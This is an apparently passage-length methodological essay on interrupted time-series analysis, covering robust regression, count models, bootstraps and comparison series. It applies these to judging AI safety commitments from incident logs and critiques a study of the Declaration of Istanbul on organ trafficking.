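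*A Robust Statistical method to Estimate the Intervention Effect with Longitudinal Data* (Islam and Heiny, 2020) applies a related idea to interrupted time series. The method takes the median of the slopes between every pair of points in each segment (the Theil-Sen estimate), then subtracts the earlier median from the later one. This estimates the slope change but not the level change. Twelve months give 66 slopes. The burst in month 12 changes 11 of them, but the median stays at 1, so the estimated slope change is still 0.

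In simulated series of 16 points with strongly skewed errors, a significance test that resamples pairwise slopes detected a slope change of 5 in 82 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary t-test. With normal errors the two had nearly equal power. However, the test treats the pairwise slopes as independent observations, although each count contributes to many slopes. Islam and Heiny report a false positive rate of only 5 percent, which is hard to reconcile with that procedure. A rough calculation for normal errors puts the rate above 10 percent.

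Their 2024 follow-up switched to Jaeckel's function, which also estimates the level change, and added a bootstrap. It compared the rank-based method with least squares on 1,000 simulated series per setting, with normal, t-distributed and Laplace errors and several levels of autocorrelation. Half of the comparisons used series whose ordinary scatter was close to 1 and replaced about 13 percent of the observations with random values between 0 and 30. In those comparisons, the rank-based method's mean squared error was 71 to 96 percent lower than that of least squares. Without these outliers, the two methods performed similarly, and least squares was slightly better when errors were normal.

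The accompanying tests did much worse when errors were autocorrelated. At ρ = 0.8 and with no outliers, the formula-based tests for both methods found a nonexistent effect up to 68 percent of the time. With outliers, the rate was still 52 or 53 percent for the rank-based test but at most 9 percent for the least-squares test. The least-squares rate fell because the outliers were independent of one another and large enough to mask the autocorrelation, but they also left the test with very little power. The rank-based fit ignored the outliers and was left with the autocorrelated errors, so a robust fit that handles bursts can still produce false positives.

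### Count models

Count models address two other problems, fitted values below zero and scatter that grows with the expected count μ. Quasi-Poisson regression fits the same curves as Poisson regression but takes the variance to be φμ instead of μ. It estimates φ with the usual overdispersion check and multiplies every standard error by √φ. A negative binomial model takes the variance to be μ + αμ² and estimates α along with the other coefficients. This form of the variance also changes how much weight each month gets. With α at 0.1, a month with an expected count of 27 gets about two and a half times the weight of a month with an expected count of 4, compared with nearly seven times under quasi-Poisson. Quasi-Poisson therefore relies more heavily on the latest months in a fast-growing log.

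A Poisson model with a variance estimated from the data and a negative binomial model both work well with plenty of data. Horton and colleagues simulated drinking trials of 200 people with overdispersed counts. Plain Poisson regression produced too many false positives on these counts, but the other two models kept the false positive rate between 4.4 and 5.2 percent. Twenty-four months of incident counts contain much less information about the variance.

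In the burst example, the overdispersion check gives a φ of only 0.7, so the quasi-Poisson correction shrinks the standard errors, and the p-value for the false 42 percent fall drops from 0.006 to about 0.004. The negative binomial model doesn't help either, because its best estimate of α is zero, which turns it back into the Poisson model. An analyst should at least keep φ from going below 1, but that only returns the p-value to 0.006.

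Autoregressive count models add the previous month's count to the equation. The version used by Liu and colleagues is

log μₜ = β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·Dₜ + β₃·(t − T)·Dₜ + γ·log(Yₜ₋₁ + 1)

where γ measures how strongly one month's count carries into the next, and adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined after a month with no incidents. This suits a scandal that keeps reporters searching, but it changes the meaning of β₂, which is now the effect given last month's count. If β₂ is −0.10 and γ is 0.4, incidents fall by about 10 percent at first. The lower counts then feed into later months, and the fall approaches 15 percent, because the long-run effect on the log scale is roughly β₂/(1 − γ).

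This dependence on the previous month's count also makes a one-month burst more likely to distort the estimated effect. With γ at 0.4, a count of 36 instead of 16 in month 12 raises the expected count for month 13 by more than a third. If the burst was a batch of old entries, month 13 will be ordinary and fall below that expected count, and the estimated effect of the commitment may include the shortfall. *Modeling of Covid-19 Pandemic in Cyprus* (2020) adds separate terms for unusual events to a related count model, with either temporary or permanent effects. An incident log needs the same treatment, so the count model should still include the burst-month indicator.

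### The residual bootstrap and the claim about autocorrelation

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by refitting the model to many artificial series, but it does not change the original estimate. If least squares gives −6.7, a least-squares bootstrap puts an interval around −6.7.

The residual bootstrap, which the 2024 follow-up used, works like this:

1. Fit the full model and save the fitted values and residuals.
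2. Draw 24 residuals at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Add them to the fitted values to make a new series, refit the model, and save the level and slope changes.
4. Repeat a thousand times or more. The middle 95 percent of the saved values is the confidence interval.

To get a p-value, the analyst fits a model with no commitment effect, builds artificial series by resampling its residuals, and counts how often they produce a test statistic at least as large as the real one.

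The bootstrap does not require normally distributed errors, but in a short series the basic version gives intervals that are too narrow. Fitted residuals are smaller than the true deviations because the lines were fitted to the same data. For least squares in the 24-month example without the burst, the bootstrap standard error is 1.16, compared with 1.27 from the formula, and the 95 percent interval is about ±2.3 instead of ±2.7. That interval would cover the true value only about 91 percent of the time, even with independent normal errors. For a series of 14 yearly points, like the organ-trafficking data the researchers later analyzed, the interval would be about a quarter narrower than the ordinary one. Multiplying the residuals by √(n/(n − 4)) before drawing from them removes most of the shortfall.

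The bootstrap does not adjust for autocorrelation, although the follow-up also claims that it does so automatically. The second step draws each residual without regard to the one before, so any correlation between neighboring months is lost in the artificial series. Shuffling the 24 residuals beforehand would give the same interval. *tsbootstrap* (2024), which describes software for resampling time series, calls methods that treat each point as independent unsuitable for such data.

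For least squares, the size of the error is easy to work out. The bootstrap variance of the level change is

(sum of squared residuals / n) × 0.674

where 0.674 depends only on the month numbers. The ordinary formula is the same except that it divides by n − 4. In a 24-month series, the bootstrap standard error is therefore always 0.91 times the ordinary one, whatever the autocorrelation. At ρ = 0.4 the true standard error is about 1.4 times the ordinary one, and so about 1.5 times the bootstrap one. A test at the 5 percent level would give a false alarm roughly 20 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent without the bootstrap.

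Yet the follow-up reports bootstrap standard errors that grow with autocorrelation while the formula-based ones do not. For least squares, the resampling it describes cannot produce this difference, because the bootstrap standard errors would always be in the same ratio to the formula-based ones. The reported figures may instead measure how much the estimates varied between simulated series, which would include the effect of autocorrelation. The follow-up's type I error rates don't show whether this is right, because they are for the formula-based tests and not for the bootstrap. Its evidence that rank-based estimates resist outliers is good, but its advice to stop worrying about autocorrelation is wrong.

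### Bootstraps that keep the months in order

An autoregressive bootstrap builds the dependence back in. Lin, Morrison and colleagues (2016), in *Properties of bootstrap tests for N‐of‐1 studies*, tested one for experiments on a single person, who uses an intervention in some periods and not in others:

1. Fit the model without an intervention effect by REML, with one autocorrelation parameter ρ.
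2. Calculate the fresh part of each deviation, zₜ = eₜ − ρ·eₜ₋₁, and shift these values to average zero.
3. Draw the z values at random and rebuild the deviations one at a time, each equal to ρ times the previous one plus the new draw.
4. Add the deviations to the fitted values, fit the full model, and divide the estimated effect by its standard error.
5. Repeat, and take as the p-value the share of results at least as far from zero as the real one.

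The simulation used 10,000 series of 28 days, with 14 days before the intervention and 14 after. At ρ = 0.7, a standard test gave false positives in 11.3 percent of series and this bootstrap in 5.1 percent. When 15 percent of the errors had 25 times the usual variance, the rates were 12.2 and 5.8 percent. A parametric version of the bootstrap, which drew the z values from a normal distribution, did slightly worse on these contaminated errors, with 7 percent false positives.

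These results are encouraging for 24 months of incidents, but the model of Lin and colleagues had only an average for each period and no trends. Segmented regression fits a sloping line to each period, which makes it underestimate the autocorrelation, ρ, by more. A bootstrap that starts from an underestimated ρ produces series with too little dependence.

The double bootstrap corrects ρ first. Its originators were McKnight, McKean and Huitema in 2000. Zhang, McKean and Huitema (2022), in *Least Squares and Robust Rank-Based Double Bootstrap Analyses for Time-Series Intervention Designs*, updated it and added a rank-based version. Their software manual, McKean and Zhang (2021), *A Double Bootstrap Method for Analyzing Linear Models with Autoregressive Errors*, sets out the stages:

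1. Estimate ρ from a regression that includes the previous month's count, make the same kind of subtraction as in Prais-Winsten regression, and refit the lines.
2. In the first bootstrap, generate 500 series with that ρ and estimate ρ again in each. The average error shows the bias, and the program corrects for it.
3. In the second bootstrap, generate 500 more series with the corrected ρ and refit the lines. The spread of these fits gives the standard errors.

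A simplified calculation shows why the first bootstrap helps. In a 24-month series with a true ρ of 0.4, the correlation estimated from the residuals averages only about 0.1. If an analyst sees 0.1 and simulates series with ρ = 0.1, the estimates from those series average about −0.1. This suggests the original estimate is 0.2 too low, so the analyst raises it to 0.3. Simulating with ρ = 0.3 gives an average of 0.03, which is 0.27 too low, so the next value is 0.1 + 0.27 = 0.37. Further rounds approach 0.4. The correction removes the average bias, but the estimate from a single series can still be far from the truth. Sometimes the estimate gets stuck at 0.99, and the software then substitutes the midpoint of a confidence interval.

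Lin and colleagues credit the original method with type I error rates closer to the nominal level and power comparable to knowing the true ρ. They objected to its computing time, which matters much less for one short series today. (In *Calibrated Percentile Double Bootstrap For Robust Linear Regression Inference* (2015), "double bootstrap" means something else: resampling each resampled dataset to calibrate an interval.)

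Of the methods here proposed specifically for short interrupted series, only the rank-based double bootstrap addresses both bursts and autocorrelation. Islam and Heiny's two methods address only bursts. But the double bootstrap subtracts ρ times the previous month's value, so a burst also distorts the month after it. With ρ at 0.4, the burst in month 12 lowers the adjusted value for month 13 from 10.6 to 17 − 0.4 × 36 = 2.6. This leaves one value too high and one too low, on either side of the interruption date. Ranks limit the influence of both, but it would still be better to deal with a known recording error before the analysis.

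### Why blocks are hard to use with 12 points a side

A block bootstrap tries to preserve autocorrelation without a formula for it:

1. Fit the lines and calculate the residuals.
2. Choose a block length and list every run of that many consecutive residuals.
3. Draw whole blocks at random and join them until the new series is long enough.
4. Add the joined residuals to the fitted values, refit, and repeat.

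Variants of the block bootstrap differ in how they form the blocks. *Forecasting* (2020), an encyclopedic review, lists versions with overlapping blocks, separate blocks, blocks that wrap around from the end of the series to the start, and blocks of random length. In every version, the blocks must be long enough to capture the dependence between observations and numerous enough to give varied samples.

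A 12-month segment is too short to provide both blocks long enough to preserve autocorrelation and enough different blocks to produce varied artificial segments. *Specifications tests for count time series models with covariates* (2023) uses a block length of about the cube root of the number of points, which is between two and three for 12 months. With blocks of three, each artificial segment consists of four blocks. Only 8 of its 11 pairs of neighboring months were neighbors in the real data, and no dependence survives beyond two months. If the autocorrelation ρ is 0.4, such blocks capture a little over half of the extra variance that autocorrelation adds to a 12-month average. Blocks of six would capture most of it, but the real segment contains only seven overlapping blocks of that length. Each artificial segment uses two of them, so only 49 artificial segments are possible, and many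 are nearly identical.

Pooling the residuals from both years helps a little if the commitment did not change the pattern of the scatter. But the blocks still consist of fitted residuals, whose autocorrelation is already too low, and keeping them in order preserves that error.

### Simulating the counts

When the monthly counts are small, adding residuals to fitted values can produce negative or fractional incidents. A parametric count bootstrap generates whole numbers instead:

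1. Fit a count model with no commitment effect, including any extra variation and dependence on the previous month.
2. Draw a count for the first month from the fitted distribution. Use it to calculate the expected count for the second month, draw that count, and continue to the end.
3. Fit the model with the commitment to the simulated series and save the test statistic.
4. Repeat, and compare the real statistic with the simulated ones.

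This procedure handles zeros and skewness well because the simulated series have them too, but its results are only as reliable as the assumed distribution. If the expected count is 15, a Poisson model generates a month with 36 or more incidents about three times in a million, while a negative binomial model with α at 0.2 does so about once in 60 months. Two years of counts are not enough to determine α reliably, so it makes sense to estimate it from a longer stretch of the same log, if the definitions were stable, and to report the result for several values of α.

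### Which remedy for which failure

None of these methods can correct a wrong counterfactual. In the 24-month example without a burst, a Poisson model with exponential growth estimates that incidents are 53 percent below the counterfactual by month 24. Bootstrapping that model would produce an interval centered near the same false figure. Robust regression would not help either, because no month is an outlier and the error is in the shape of the trend.

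Rank-based and least-squares results are still worth reporting together. If they differ sharply, as they do for the burst in month 12, a few months are strongly influencing the result, and the analyst should read the entries for those months before choosing between the estimates.

| Failure | Possible remedies | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Burst from a recording error | Correct the entries; an indicator chosen in advance; Huber or rank-based regression | An indicator chosen after seeing the data overstates certainty; robust lines need enough ordinary months |
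| Real cluster of harm | Keep it in the record and count clusters separately | Robust methods discount it; clusters are rare in a short series |
| Skewed or heavy-tailed errors | Rank-based regression with a bootstrap | The basic residual bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow |
| Overdispersion | Quasi-Poisson or negative binomial model | Twenty-four months say little about the variance; a burst may not register |
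| Small counts and many zeros | Count model with a parametric bootstrap | Depends on the assumed distribution |
| Autocorrelation | REML; autoregressive or double bootstrap | ρ remains uncertain; independent resampling ignores it; blocks are too short |
| Burst and autocorrelation together | Rank-based double bootstrap, after correcting known errors | Assumes straight lines and one pattern of dependence |
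| Wrong trend, or another event at the same time | None of these methods | Needs a longer history or a comparison series |

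## Checks against randomised trials and the use of comparison series

A randomised trial can show whether the earlier trend would have continued without the intervention, because its control group experiences everything else that the treated group does. Robust regression and bootstraps cannot show this. Researchers therefore test interrupted time series against finished trials, which is called a within-study comparison. They discard the control group, analyse the treated group as a before-and-after series, and compare the result with the trial's.

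### Single series against trials

Atle Fretheim and colleagues first checked an interrupted time series against a randomised trial in 2013. The Commonwealth Fund's *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis Yielded an Effect Estimate* describes the two methods as equally valid in that case and notes that the finding needed replication. Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable*, then screened 524 trials of changes to health services, most of which had no suitable or available data. They reanalysed eight, which gave nine comparisons because one trial tested two interventions. In eight of the nine, the 95 percent confidence intervals from the series and the trial overlapped.

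That is a lenient test. Five of the nine series had only three to five time points before the intervention, and their estimates were mostly too imprecise to contradict a trial. The other four are more informative:

| Intervention | Time points before and after | Single series compared with trial |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts asking doctors to record missing diagnoses | 26 and 26 | Similar effects |
| Support for prescribing a recommended blood pressure drug | 12 and 12 | Similar effects |
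| Chest pain units in hospitals | 11 and 11 | Opposite signs |
| Messages to doctors about diabetes care | 24 and 35 | Apparent benefit that the trial did not find |

The trial and the series count as agreeing on chest pain units because their intervals just overlap. The trial estimated that the units raised hospital admissions by 1.5 percentage points (−2.7 to 5.8), while the series estimated a fall of 5.2 points (−9.0 to −1.3). If the two estimates were independent, the difference between them would have a p-value of about 0.02. It isn't obvious which is wrong, because admissions at the two groups of hospitals were already trending in opposite directions before the units opened, and the conventional trial analysis ignored those trends.

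The diabetes series, the longest of the nine, is a clearer failure. The share of patients meeting a blood sugar target had been falling and stopped falling when the messages began, but the same thing happened at the practices that received no messages. Fretheim and colleagues could not find out why. Once they subtracted the control practices' figures from those of the treated practices, the series agreed with the trial.

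Teddy Svoronos tested the single series against two trials in a dissertation, *Evaluating Health Interventions Over Time*. *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, a 2019 paper by Svoronos and the economist Katherine Baicker, used the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment as its benchmark, in which the state filled Medicaid places by lottery. A single series of lottery winners would have given large, statistically significant effects of the wrong sign. One plausible reason is that people sign up for insurance when they are ill or expect medical bills, so their use of care changes over the following months with or without coverage. The losers had signed up at the same time, so these changes do not affect a comparison of winners with losers.

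### Series with a comparison group

The most favourable evidence is for the comparative interrupted time series, which adds a comparison group that did not get the intervention and was not randomly chosen. Coopersmith, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design*, combined 12 studies and found an average error between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations. The error was below 0.10 in all but one study. Zurovac, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs*, treat an error of 0.10 as tolerable. On a school test, an error of that size would move a pupil from the median to the 54th percentile.

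School studies suggest that the comparative design can fail when earlier trends are unstable. *The Validity and Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design* (St. Clair, Hallberg and Cook, 2016) compared the design's estimates with the results of three trials, two in Indiana and one in Florida. *The Internal Validity of the School-Level Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design* (Sims, Anders and Zieger, 2022) reports that the estimates came within 0.02 school-level standard deviations of the trial results in the two comparisons with stable earlier trends, but missed by a substantial amount in the third, where the trends were very unstable. In three further comparisons by Hallberg and colleagues, the error depended strongly on how the researchers modeled the trends.

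Sims and colleagues added four English trials and found an average error of 0.03 school-level standard deviations. The trials were noisy, with standard errors from 0.10 to 0.84 on the same scale, so no single comparison is strong evidence. They had to drop eight of the 19 candidate trials because a reform of the national exams fell inside the period they needed.

National exam results are among the most stable outcomes in social policy. AI incident logs have rising counts, new products every few weeks and changing definitions, so they are closer to the trial with unstable trends. Evaluators should not expect the small average errors found for schools to apply to them. Most evaluations of an AI commitment would also start with a single series and no comparison, a design that has matched trial results much less well.

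### Events and actions around the date

In their tutorial, Lopez Bernal and colleagues single out other events around the time of a policy as a special problem, because they may also affect the outcome. Such events are common in AI. In the eight days before companies signed the Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o and Google began putting AI-written answers at the top of its US search results. If these launches raised incidents that summer, the rise could easily have hidden a benefit from the commitments, and a longer series would not have separated the two effects.

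Companies may also act before the official date. Mathes, Röding and colleagues (2024), in *Interrupted Time Series for Assessing the Causality of Intervention Effects*, give the announcement of a law as an example and recommend a transition phase. Early action can cause a large bias. Suppose a commitment prevents four incidents a month, but the company changes its practices two months before signing. In the 24-month example, the low counts in months 11 and 12 lower the projection, and the estimated level change is −1.5 instead of −4. By month 24 the estimated effect is +1.6, so a useful commitment looks slightly harmful.

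### A curve that looks like a break

Slowing growth can look like a benefit, just as steady exponential growth can look like a harmful change of slope. Suppose there is no policy, and the monthly incident count at first rises by about 1.5 a month, with that rise shrinking by 0.04 every month. Lines fitted to the first and second years give a level change of only −0.2 but a slope change of −0.48. Together, these changes would make it appear that 35 incidents were prevented over the second year.

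Adding a t² term for the whole series would remove this false effect. In a 24-month series, the term also quadruples the standard error of the slope change but raises that of the level change by only 4 percent, so an abrupt drop is much more convincing than a gradual one.

The cigarette tax that Mathes and colleagues use as their worked example has this weakness. After Pennsylvania raised the tax, the share of young adults who smoked immediately changed by −0.20 percentage points, with an interval from −1.86 to 1.46. The slope changed by −0.27 points a quarter, with an interval that excluded zero. They attribute the slope change to the tax with fairly high certainty because the original researchers found no other policy at the time. But if smoking had started to decline faster for other reasons, the slope would have changed in the same way. They note that nobody checked an outcome the tax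 should not affect, such as alcohol consumption.

### A commitment signed after a scandal

Suppose a scandal breaks in month 11 of the 24-month example and prompts reporters to look for similar cases. The log gains 16 extra incidents that month, then 8, 4 and 2 in the next three months. At the start of month 13, the company at the center of the scandal signs a safety commitment that has no effect.

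Least squares gives a level change of −5.6 and a slope change of −1.03 per month. The commitment appears to have prevented about 135 incidents in its first year, and its estimated effect in month 24 is −16.9 incidents, with a p-value of about 0.005. Fading attention and an effective commitment would both lower counts after month 12, so no model of the errors can separate them.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of a bad month to be followed by a better one, produces a milder version of the same problem without any scandal. Suppose monthly counts vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 4, and governments demand a commitment whenever a count is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the trend. Those months will average 7.8 incidents above the trend. If the high month is month 12, which has a weight of one third in the projection, a commitment with no effect would appear to prevent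 2.6 incidents in its first month, or 16 percent of the 16 expected.

Linden says an interrupted time series mitigates regression to the mean. That is right when the history is long, but 12 months of history give only weak protection. With 48 earlier months, the same bad month would bias the level change by only about 0.6.

### The controlled model

A comparison series from another place, group of people or outcome can help with all of these problems if it shares them. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, describe how trends in traffic deaths changed in San Diego and Arizona after new laws, but not in El Paso. *Effect of family medicine groups on visits to the emergency department*, a study of diabetic patients in Quebec, used the patients' visits for appendicitis as a comparison. Better primary care would not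 prevent appendicitis, but a change in how hospitals worked could affect both kinds of visit.

The controlled model puts both series in one regression:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·Dₜ + β₃·(t − T)·Dₜ + β₄·Z + β₅·Z·t + β₆·Z·Dₜ + β₇·Z·(t − T)·Dₜ + εₜ

Z is 1 for the series under the policy and 0 for the comparison. The first four coefficients now describe the comparison series. β₄ is the gap between the two lines at month 0, and β₅ is the difference between their slopes before the policy. β₆ is the treated series' level change minus the comparison's, and β₇ does the same for the slope change. (Linden prints the uncentered version, in which β₆ would be a gap at month 0.)

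If the scandal caused the same surge at companies that did not sign, their level change would also be −5.6 and β₆ would correctly be 0. If the surge at those companies were only half as large because reporters paid them less attention, β₆ would be −2.8.

Linden uses β₄ and β₅ to check whether the two series were comparable beforehand. This check is weak with only a year of data. With Poisson-like scatter, the slopes would have to differ by about one incident a month for the difference to be statistically significant, which is as large as the entire trend in the 24-month example.

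The second series also adds noise. If its scatter is as large as the first series' and independent of it, the standard error of the effect rises by a factor of √2, even before any correction for autocorrelation. The smallest level change detectable with 80 percent power rises from 9.7 incidents to about 13.3, or 83 percent of the expected count. In the chest pain study, adding the control hospitals widened the confidence interval from 7.7 to 13 percentage points. Subtracting one series from the other reduces the noise only if the correlation r between their monthly deviations is above 0.5, because the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − r).

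### Different start dates and withdrawal

Lopez Bernal and colleagues describe two other additions, one of which is to introduce the policy in different places at different times. A single outside event might explain one drop, but it is unlikely to explain five drops at different dates, each following a local start. The AI companies that promised safety frameworks published them over more than a year, which provides some variation in timing. But they chose their own dates, and a company that publishes after a bad month reintroduces the problem of regression to the mean. State laws have firmer dates, but the same chatbot usually serves every state, and a developer may change it everywhere to comply with one state's law.

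Another check is to withdraw the policy and see whether the effect reverses. A company that formally dropped a rule would provide this test without intending to. If incidents stayed low, the rule might have been useless or the habits it created might have lasted, so a reversal is more informative than the lack of one. If a company quietly stops honoring a commitment, the analyst has no withdrawal date to use.

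### Placebo dates

A placebo date is a month when nothing happened. If the method finds equally large effects at such dates, the effect at the real one means little. *Temporal Discontinuity Designs*, a textbook chapter, recommends this along with placebo populations, which the policy never reached. To turn the check into a p-value:

1. Choose a window, such as three months on each side of the date, and estimate the level change at the real date.
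2. Estimate it in the same way at every earlier date whose window ends before the policy begins.
3. Count the placebo estimates at least as far from zero as the real one. If there are b of them among N placebo dates, p = (1 + b)/(1 + N).

With N placebo dates, the p-value cannot be below 1/(N + 1). Twelve earlier months allow seven placebo dates with three-month windows, from month 4 to month 10, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, or 0.125. Even if a commitment ended all incidents overnight, the result would not be significant at the 5 percent level. Reaching that level takes at least 19 placebo dates, which require 24 months of history with three-month windows or 42 months with one-year windows. Neighboring windows also share most of their months, so their estimates are not independent and the p-value is only approximate.

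In the scandal example, the seven placebo dates give level changes between −5.2 and +6.8. The real date gives −11.5, the largest change in size of the eight, so p is 1/8, or 0.125. This is the smallest p-value the test can produce with eight dates, even though the commitment had no effect. Placebo dates show how often the series jumps without a policy change, but they cannot rule out another cause that occurred at the same time as the policy.

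Another useful check is to leave out the months just before and after the date. If the estimate depends on those months, anticipation or a surge is a likely explanation.

### Would companies that did not sign make a sound comparison?

For a voluntary commitment, the obvious comparison is companies that did not sign. They face roughly the same news cycle and growth in AI use. Across 39 within-study comparisons, Zurovac and colleagues found that errors were smaller when the comparison group was local, meaning in the same market as the treated group. Errors were also smaller when researchers had an earlier measure of the outcome and a range of other background data.

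But companies in the same market affect each other. Suppose a commitment prevents five incidents a month at the companies that signed, and their competitors copy the new safeguards and prevent three. The controlled estimate is a reduction of two, although the total benefit is eight. If instead the competitors copy nothing, and three of the five incidents move to their products because users who are refused go elsewhere, the controlled estimate is a reduction of eight, although the total fell by only two. Distinguishing these cases requires a good estimate of what each series would have done without the commitment, as well as the incident counts.

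Media attention is also only partly shared. A summit may increase coverage of every AI company, and a comparison series can remove that effect. But a scandal draws attention to one company, which is then under the most pressure to sign. The signatories of the White House and Seoul commitments also included the largest developers, so a smaller firm's count may follow a different trend because of its size. Using percentage changes helps adjust for differences in the size of the counts, but not for differences in their trends.

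Incident types outside the commitment avoid some of this. For Character.AI's ban on open-ended conversations for under-18s, incidents involving adults on the same service would be affected by the same models, the same press coverage and much of the same growth. Some minors would presumably claim to be adults, which would move harm into the comparison series. The small number of incidents is a bigger obstacle. The self-harm entries that Mengesha and colleagues found for 2025 average one a month across all chatbots, so monthly counts for one company, split by age, would be almost all zeros.

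Political deepfakes are a possible comparison for intimate ones when evaluating the TAKE IT DOWN Act, since people can make both with similar tools. But elections cause bursts in the political series that don't appear in the intimate one, as with the Kosovo entries. The same few editors also search for both kinds of deepfake. If they spend a month searching one country's political press, they may have less time to find intimate deepfakes, and the comparison series would rise while the treated one fell.

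## A voluntary declaration judged by internet reports

Researchers have already used an interrupted time series to judge a voluntary declaration on the organ trade, with crimes reported on the internet as the outcome. In spring 2008, The Transplantation Society and the International Society of Nephrology brought more than 150 doctors, officials, social scientists and ethicists to a summit in Istanbul. The summit produced *The declaration of Istanbul on organ trafficking and transplant tourism* (2008). It called for bans on organ trafficking, on buying and selling organs, and on transplant tourism, which mostly means traveling abroad for an organ obtained in one of those ways.

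The Declaration was not binding. Its participants "suggest" strategies and planned to submit the text to health authorities "for consideration". More than 135 medical societies and government bodies later endorsed it, according to *The Declaration of ISTANBUL*, but countries did not sign it. Islam and Heiny, who tested their robust methods on the Declaration, still describe "signee" countries that must introduce programs against trafficking. A country seems to count as a participant because people from it attended the meeting.

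### Counting crimes with a search engine

No complete record of the trade was available. A Council of Europe (2018) document describes the exact extent of transplant tourism as unknown. For 2007, Capron and Delmonico, in *Preventing Trafficking in Organs for Transplantation*, give a conservative estimate of 5 percent of the roughly 100,000 organs transplanted each year, while *The Declaration of ISTANBUL* gives up to 10 percent of transplants.

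For *Assessing the Potential Impact of the Declaration of Istanbul 2008* (2020), a team led by Mohammad Islam therefore searched Google for "kidney trade", "kidney sale", "organ trafficking" and "transplant tourism". The searches covered 15 participating and 10 other countries, from six years before the Declaration to eight years after. Islam and Heiny then used data for 11 randomly chosen participating countries: Brazil, Colombia, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines, Thailand and Turkey. Each country had 14 annual figures, six for 2002–2007 and eight for 2008–2015. The summit opened on April 30, 2008, so a third of the first "after" year came before it. Islam and Heiny calculated reports per million people and took the logarithm because growth in some countries looked exponential.

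The number of search results can differ from the number of crimes, because one case can produce hundreds of pages and other pages describe a new law or a conference. Any page that gives the Declaration's full title contains two of the four search phrases. *The Global Role of Kidney Transplantation* describes a scheme in Iran in which the government and the patient both help pay the seller, so "kidney sale" there need not refer to a crime.

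The counts are also unstable. Davis, in *A difference of a factor of 70,000 between hit counts*, warns that two people running the same query can get substantially different numbers, and mentions a 2005 search for "Chirac OR Sarkozy" that returned fewer results than "Chirac" alone. Islam and Heiny's figures appear to date from 2018, so a search for 2002 would have found only pages that had survived 16 years and still carried their original date. Search engines delete old pages and re-date others when they update their records, which makes growth look faster than it was.

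Dividing by population helps little, because the number of pages depends much more on how many people and newspapers are online. A population that grows at a steady rate is a straight line on a log scale, so dividing by it lowers the slopes before and after 2008 by the same amount and leaves the slope change unchanged.

### What the analyses found

*Assessing the Potential Impact of the Declaration of Istanbul 2008* estimated a slope change for each country and combined them in a meta-analysis. After the Declaration, reporting of "organ trafficking" and "transplant tourism" fell significantly compared with the earlier trend, while reporting of "kidney sale" and "kidney trade" rose significantly. The researchers took the falls as a sign that the Declaration was working, and suggested that it could also have caused the rises by increasing public awareness. Either interpretation could be true,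 but if both falls and rises are credited to the Declaration's success, neither could count as evidence against it.

Islam and Heiny analyzed the 11 participating countries twice. Their first paper compared least squares with the median of the slopes between pairs of years. Their second, *Rank-based regression with bootstrapping and the least square regression* (2024), used rank-based regression, which limits the influence of extreme years, and recalculated the intervals by resampling the residuals.

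| Paper | Method | Countries with a significantly slower rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Least squares | India, Pakistan, Philippines, Thailand |
| 2020 | Median of pairwise slopes | The same four, plus Iran and Mexico |
| 2024 | Least squares | Most of the 11, but not India |
| 2024 | Least squares with bootstrap | India as well |
| 2024 | Rank-based | Iran, Mexico, Pakistan, Philippines, Thailand |
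| 2024 | Rank-based with bootstrap | The same five, plus India |

Colombia, Nigeria and Turkey showed no significant slowdown under any method. The number of reports kept rising after 2008, so the finding is only that it rose more slowly.

Least squares gives different results in the two papers, although the data and the model appear to be the same, and Islam and Heiny do not explain why. The 2020 table may contain a mistake. For Iran, it gives a slope change of −0.01 by least squares (95 percent interval −0.06 to 0.03) and −0.145 by the robust method (−0.18 to −0.09). Mexico has a similar gap. An outlier can make the two methods disagree, but a single outlier large enough to cause Iran's gap would have raised the least-squares standard error to at least 0.059, and the table gives 0.021. If the least-squares estimates for Iran and Mexico are misprints, least squares probably identified the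 same six countries as the robust method, which would remove the robust method's apparent advantage on these data.

In 2024, Islam and Heiny concluded that the rank-based bootstrap gave "the best results" for all 11 countries, meaning the narrowest intervals and the most significant findings. But nobody knows the true effect in these countries, so neither narrow intervals nor significant findings show that a method is accurate. Halving every standard error for no reason would also produce both. For least squares with 14 points, their bootstrap's 95 percent interval would indicate a nonexistent slope change about 13 percent of the time, even if the errors were independent and normal. India, which the bootstrap added to the significant findings, is the kind of borderline case that becomes significant when intervals are too narrow.

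### Would growth have slowed anyway?

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the slowdown. Eleven tests at the 5 percent level would produce about half a false positive on average, and even a test that rejects too often should not produce five or six. However, the 11 countries share a search engine and much of the same internet, so anything that slowed the growth of web pages after 2008 would affect many of them at once. A meta-analysis that treats the five significant results as independent will therefore overstate the certainty of its estimate.

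Growth in web reporting was likely to slow eventually as more of the world's news went online. Suppose the Declaration did nothing, and annual growth, measured on the log scale, fell by two percentage points every year, from 30 percent in 2003 to 8 percent in 2014. Lines fitted to the two periods would show a slope change of −0.14 and almost no level change. Pakistan's least-squares estimate in the 2020 paper is also −0.14, and Thailand's is −0.15. Leaving aside any level change, Thailand's estimate implies that reports in 2015 were 65 percent below the counterfactual. But that counterfactual assumes that six years of exponential growth would have continued for another eight.

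The series has only six yearly data points before the summit and eight after, while the textbook chapter *Interrupted Time Series* calls for at least eight on each side. The earlier segment contributes 71 percent of the variance of the slope change, and one unusual year can change the result a lot. If reports in 2007 were 50 percent above the trend, that alone would shift the slope change by −0.06, which is more than the entire estimate for India. The organizers called the summit because the trade had become a prominent problem, so unusually heavy coverage just before it would not be surprising.

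The Durbin-Watson test detected no autocorrelation in any country, and Islam and Heiny inferred that inflated false positive rates should not be a major concern. This is very weak evidence with 14 points, because the test usually misses even extreme autocorrelation in series of 24 points.

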